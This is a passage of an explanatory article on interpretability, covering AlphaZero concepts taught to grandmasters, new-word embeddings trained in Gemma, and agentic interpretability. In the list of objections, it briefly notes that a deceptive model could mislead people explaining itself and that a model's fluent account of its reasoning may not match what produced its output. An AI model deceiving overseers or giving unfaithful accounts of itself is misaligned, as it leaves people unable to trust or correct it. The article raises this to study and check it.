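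All four players improved, but the study was very small. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average. That looks too low, because scores change by whole puzzles, and this average and split would then give a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be statistically significant if the 13 results were independent, but they may not be, since each player contributed three or four of them. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

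A bigger problem is that no grandmaster studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles for comparison. The researchers made this comparison only when they trained the early version of AlphaZero. The grandmasters may have improved because the new puzzles were easier, or because they had learned to look for surprising moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, though they think players at this level already look for such moves.

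The Lichess post also suggests that grandmasters often know the idea behind a move but reject it because they miss something later in the sequence. Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea in chess, so the player in the bishop puzzle may have known the concept but been unable to calculate as well as AlphaZero. If so, it is less clear what the grandmasters learned from the examples.

### New words for machine concepts

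The grandmasters learned from examples but had no word for what they had learned. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people need new words for machine concepts, partly because old words encourage them to see what they expect. For example, researchers once found a single number inside a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". The name suggests that the number measures what people mean by sentiment, whereas a new word would remind them to check where the two differ.

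Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers put the new word in a set of requests, pair each request with a preferred and a rejected answer, and adjust the new word's embedding until the preferred answers become more likely. They change nothing else in the model, so it behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

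To capture what Gemma, a small Google model, considers a good answer, researchers had it write several answers to each request and score them. They used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred example and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. When they later asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma gave an effusive recipe. When they asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. A person could learn from this that Gemma tends to give refusals low scores. The effect was modest, with average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

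One objection to inventing new words is that people can describe any concept in words they already have. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the description might be long, and that a short word is easier to combine with others, as "house" is in "houseboat". They also concede that having a word for a concept doesn't mean people understand it. Training teaches the model what the new word means, but people still have to learn it.

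The model may be able to explain the word. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers, and asked Gemma what each one meant. They tested a description by replacing the new word with it in the request and checking whether the answers changed in the same way. On average, the new words moved the answers 92% of the way from Gemma's usual behaviour to the behaviour in the training examples. Long descriptions, which another model compiled from Gemma's replies, moved them 83% of the way.

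A description can work on a model without making sense to a person. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a new word that meant single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request shortened the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model, from 37 sentences to 4. A person told that the new word meant "lack" would probably not guess that it had to do with length. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. They tested the descriptions on models, so the results don't show whether people would learn the right concept from them.

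### A machine that teaches its own concepts

A teacher who noticed that "lack" had confused the listener would try something else. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that language models should do the same when they explain themselves. In agentic interpretability, a model takes the initiative in a conversation to help a person understand it. It tracks what the person knows and finds confusing, and uses this to help them improve their mental model of it. Language models already infer some things about their users, but here they would do so in order to teach.

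Kim and colleagues imagine a chess program that can talk. It finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower, positional play, so it introduces a new concept through puzzles slightly too hard for the player to solve alone. Unlike the four grandmasters, the player can ask questions. The paper reports no experiment.

It does set out several problems with the idea:

- A deceptive model could mislead the person, and a conversation may miss important behaviour. For high-stakes safety work, Kim and colleagues think it may be better to examine the model's internal workings directly.
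- Models often don't know why they behave as they do. A native speaker can likewise use grammar correctly without being able to state the rules.
- The person's replies shape the explanation, so no two conversations are the same, and researchers will find it hard to repeat an experiment or compare methods fairly.

*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) repeats the concern about conversations taking different paths and adds that a model's fluent account of its reasoning may not describe what produced its output. Kim and colleagues suggest that researchers could interrupt or alter a model's internal activity while it explains itself and check whether its account matches what happens.

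They also suggest using language models in place of people for cheap early tests. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) includes such a test for explanations in general, with instructions for a model to pretend to be a study participant. The model sees examples described by five features, along with altered versions that would get the opposite label, and then has to label a new case. This could help researchers discard bad explanations quickly. But the "lack" example shows why such tests can't replace tests on people, since a model might learn from an explanation that would mean nothing to a person.

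### Telling the machine's concept from a familiar one

Kim and colleagues recommend checking what a person has learned by asking them to apply the concept to new cases and comparing their answers with the machine's. If the machine's answers aren't available, researchers can measure whether the person gets better at the task, for example whether a chess player's rating rises. The computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a similar standard in 1988, calling machine learning "ultra-strong" if the machine could teach people what it had learned and so improve their performance.

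Neither test is enough if a familiar concept would give the same results. Suppose the owner of the room studies some examples and concludes that the fan comes on when a room is warmer than 20.5°C. Her rule gives the same result as the program's in every room with a 2.5-metre ceiling, so she could predict the fan correctly in a hundred such rooms without having learned that ceiling height matters.

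| Room | Temperature | Height | Program's feature | Fan comes on | Her prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 20°C | 2.5 m | 506 | No | No |
| Living room | 22°C | 2.5 m | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| Church hall | 18°C | 6 m | 576 | Yes | No |
| Attic | 21°C | 1.8 m | 520 | No | Yes |

Only the church hall and the attic reveal her mistake. As with the children's subtraction errors, the tester has to think of the concepts a learner might have picked up instead, and choose cases where those concepts would lead to a different answer from the intended one. This is harder with AlphaZero, because nobody can state its concept in words. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what the two puzzles described above have in common.

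Researchers could still test whether grandmasters had learned particular substitutes for AlphaZero's concept. If they had learned only that provoking a weakness is often good, they should fail puzzles where doing so looks attractive but AlphaZero plays something else. The test could also include positions where AlphaZero chooses the obvious move. A grandmaster who had only learned to expect surprises would get more of these wrong after studying the examples than before.
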